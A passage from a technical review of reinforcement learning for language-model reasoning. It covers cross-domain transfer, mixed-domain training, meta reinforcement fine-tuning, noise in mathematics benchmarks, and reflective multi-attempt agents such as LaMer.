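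Some of the gain does not require training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%.

These results weaken the evidence for transfer into mathematics. Shao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller of the two models in the cross-domain study, and it improved even when only wrong answers earned rewards. Logic puzzles provide better evidence of learning, because training on other domains helped little. Cheng and colleagues found that their final models solved logic puzzles that the base models failed to solve even with many attempts. On AIME, however, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version when both had 64 attempts per problem, so training mainly made correct answers more frequent.

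### Several domains at once

Cheng and colleagues also trained models on all six domains together, with 3,000 problems from each. These models generally did as well as models trained only on the domain being tested, and sometimes better. Because the mixed set had six times as many problems as each single-domain set, the result is stronger evidence that the domains do little harm to one another than that mixing saves training. Using the same rewards, 0 or 1, in every domain also helped by removing the differences in reward scale that caused so much interference on Atari.

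They then trained on the full collection and compared their models with other open models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base models. Across 17 tests, the smaller model averaged 43.3%, against 35.4% for the next best, and the larger one averaged 54.2%, against 47.5%. Much of this lead came from domains in which the other models had had little training. On a logic test called Zebra Puzzle, the smaller model scored 39.4%, while the models it was compared with scored no more than 1%. On the two tests outside the six domains, the smaller model scored slightly below the best of the other models, while the larger one led on both, though by only 0.2 points on one.

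Studies from 2026 agree that mixing domains can work but not that it always does:

- *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference between mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use by agents. Training on any of the other four alone did not improve tool use, but adding them to tool-use training did.
- *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that mixed training worked best for science, logic and puzzles. Mathematics did better when the model trained on the domains one after another.
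- *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that a model trained on mixed domains fell clearly short of single-domain models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and by less in code.

The last paper studies how updates from different domains interact across training steps. Methods such as PCGrad cannot detect these interactions because they compare gradients within a single step. The order of training and the choice of domains therefore matter, and the case for simple mixing is strongest for reasoning problems with checkable answers.

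### Meta-learning within one answer

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and may try several approaches in that text. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats each approach as an episode and the whole text as a trial. Unlike an RL² agent, the model receives no reward between episodes at test time, so it has to evaluate for itself whether an approach is working.

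Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so it gives useful and useless steps equal credit when the answer is correct. Qu and colleagues studied a model with 32 billion weights derived from DeepSeek-R1. On problems where it wrote more than 40 episodes, its accuracy did not rise steadily as it wrote more, and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several answers often worked better.

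Their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds a reward for progress. The progress made by an episode is

J(after the episode) − J(before it),

where J is the model's chance of being right if it has to stop and answer at that point. If an episode raises this chance from 30% to 50%, its progress is 0.2. MRT estimates J by interrupting the model and sampling several immediate answers.

The baseline was GRPO trained on the same problems with a reward only for the final answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics tests.

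| Starting model, 1.5 billion weights | Before | GRPO | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues correctly describe MRT's gain as two to three times that of GRPO, but the methods differ by only about one point. The saving in tokens is more substantial, since MRT needed about two thirds as many as GRPO for the same accuracy. Simply penalising long answers reduced DeepScaleR's average to 50.8%.

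### Noise in mathematics tests

Differences of one point are hard to measure on these tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine trained models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. Scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

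They report a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 for R1-Distill-Qwen, one of the models in the MRT experiment. Qu and colleagues averaged 20 answers per problem, which would reduce this to about 1.1 points. MRT scored 30.3% on that test and GRPO 29.8%, a difference well within the noise. The evidence for MRT comes from small gains on most of the tests for both models. None of these figures account for how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

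Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested many published models under the same conditions. Most attempts to improve R1-Distill-Qwen with more reinforcement learning had no significant effect. DeepScaleR was the clear exception, raising AIME 2024 from 28.7% to 37.0% and AIME 2025 from 22.3% to 30.3%. Reinforcement learning did improve models that had not already learned from a reasoning model's solutions. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, depending on the method. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

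They also found that supervised fine-tuning carried over to the newer AIME 2025 better than reinforcement learning did. This does not necessarily contradict Huan and colleagues, who tested whether mathematics training helps in other domains rather than on new problems in the same domain. The retested models also differed in their training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

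### Agents that try again

For agents that act in games or on websites, meta-learning has produced larger gains. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, which gives a model up to three attempts at a task. After each failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, then starts again from the same position with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context. Its weights stay fixed during testing.

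In training, rewards from later attempts count towards earlier actions, multiplied by 0.6 for each step back to an earlier attempt. If the agent succeeds on the third attempt and earns a reward of 1, its actions in the first attempt receive a credit of 0.36. As in RL², this makes early exploration worthwhile. The reflections receive credit in the same way.

The strongest baseline used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, model (Qwen3-4B) and number of attempts per update, but trained on each attempt independently. The table shows success rates in per cent.

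| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and the shopping task, LaMer did worse than the baseline on the first attempt and overtook it on the second, as expected of an agent that explores first. The gain on Sokoban is more surprising, because the whole board is visible and exploration reveals nothing hidden. It fits the argument by Ghosh and colleagues that memory also helps when an agent sees everything but has not learned how to solve the task.

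The reflections seem to matter more than the record of past moves. LaMer did slightly better on Sokoban with reflections alone than with both, and clearly better on the other two tasks. With only the record, its success rate on Sokoban fell to 34.8%, below the ordinary agent's. LaMer takes about twice as long to train, because each attempt can start only after the previous one finishes.

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of household task in a text-based simulator and tested them on two others. On cooling an object and putting it away, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time and the ordinary agent 58.1%. On finding and placing two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. The test tasks were new but similar to the training tasks, which included heating an object and putting it away.

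Several groups extended this approach in 2026. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents to reflect between attempts and reports relative improvements of 9.2% to 19.3% over ordinary reinforcement learning across eight benchmarks. *MAGE* (2026) applied similar training to multiplayer games, and the agents also adapted to unfamiliar opponents. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) reports substantial improvements on a range of unseen tasks.

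### Unseen agent environments

Ordinary reinforcement learning also transfers between agent environments, but usually only a little. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models in one environment at a time and tested them in others with different actions and background knowledge. The average gain in these other environments was 3.3 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 3.4 points for one with 7 billion, far below the gains in the training environments. Results varied widely between pairs of training and test environments. Training on a question-answering task with web search raised the larger model's shopping score by 18.5 points, while some other pairs reduced performance.

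A less realistic training environment can work better than a more realistic one. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on Sokoban improved performance in a simulated science laboratory more than training on household tasks did, although the household tasks look more similar to the laboratory. Training transferred better from environments with more information in each state and tasks that required longer planning. Small random changes to the states during training also helped.

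The same study found that supervised training before reinforcement learning protected the model against forgetting, but weakened generalisation to domains absent from the supervised data. Having the model reason step by step during reinforcement learning did not always raise its score in the training environment, but it was important for preserving performance elsewhere.
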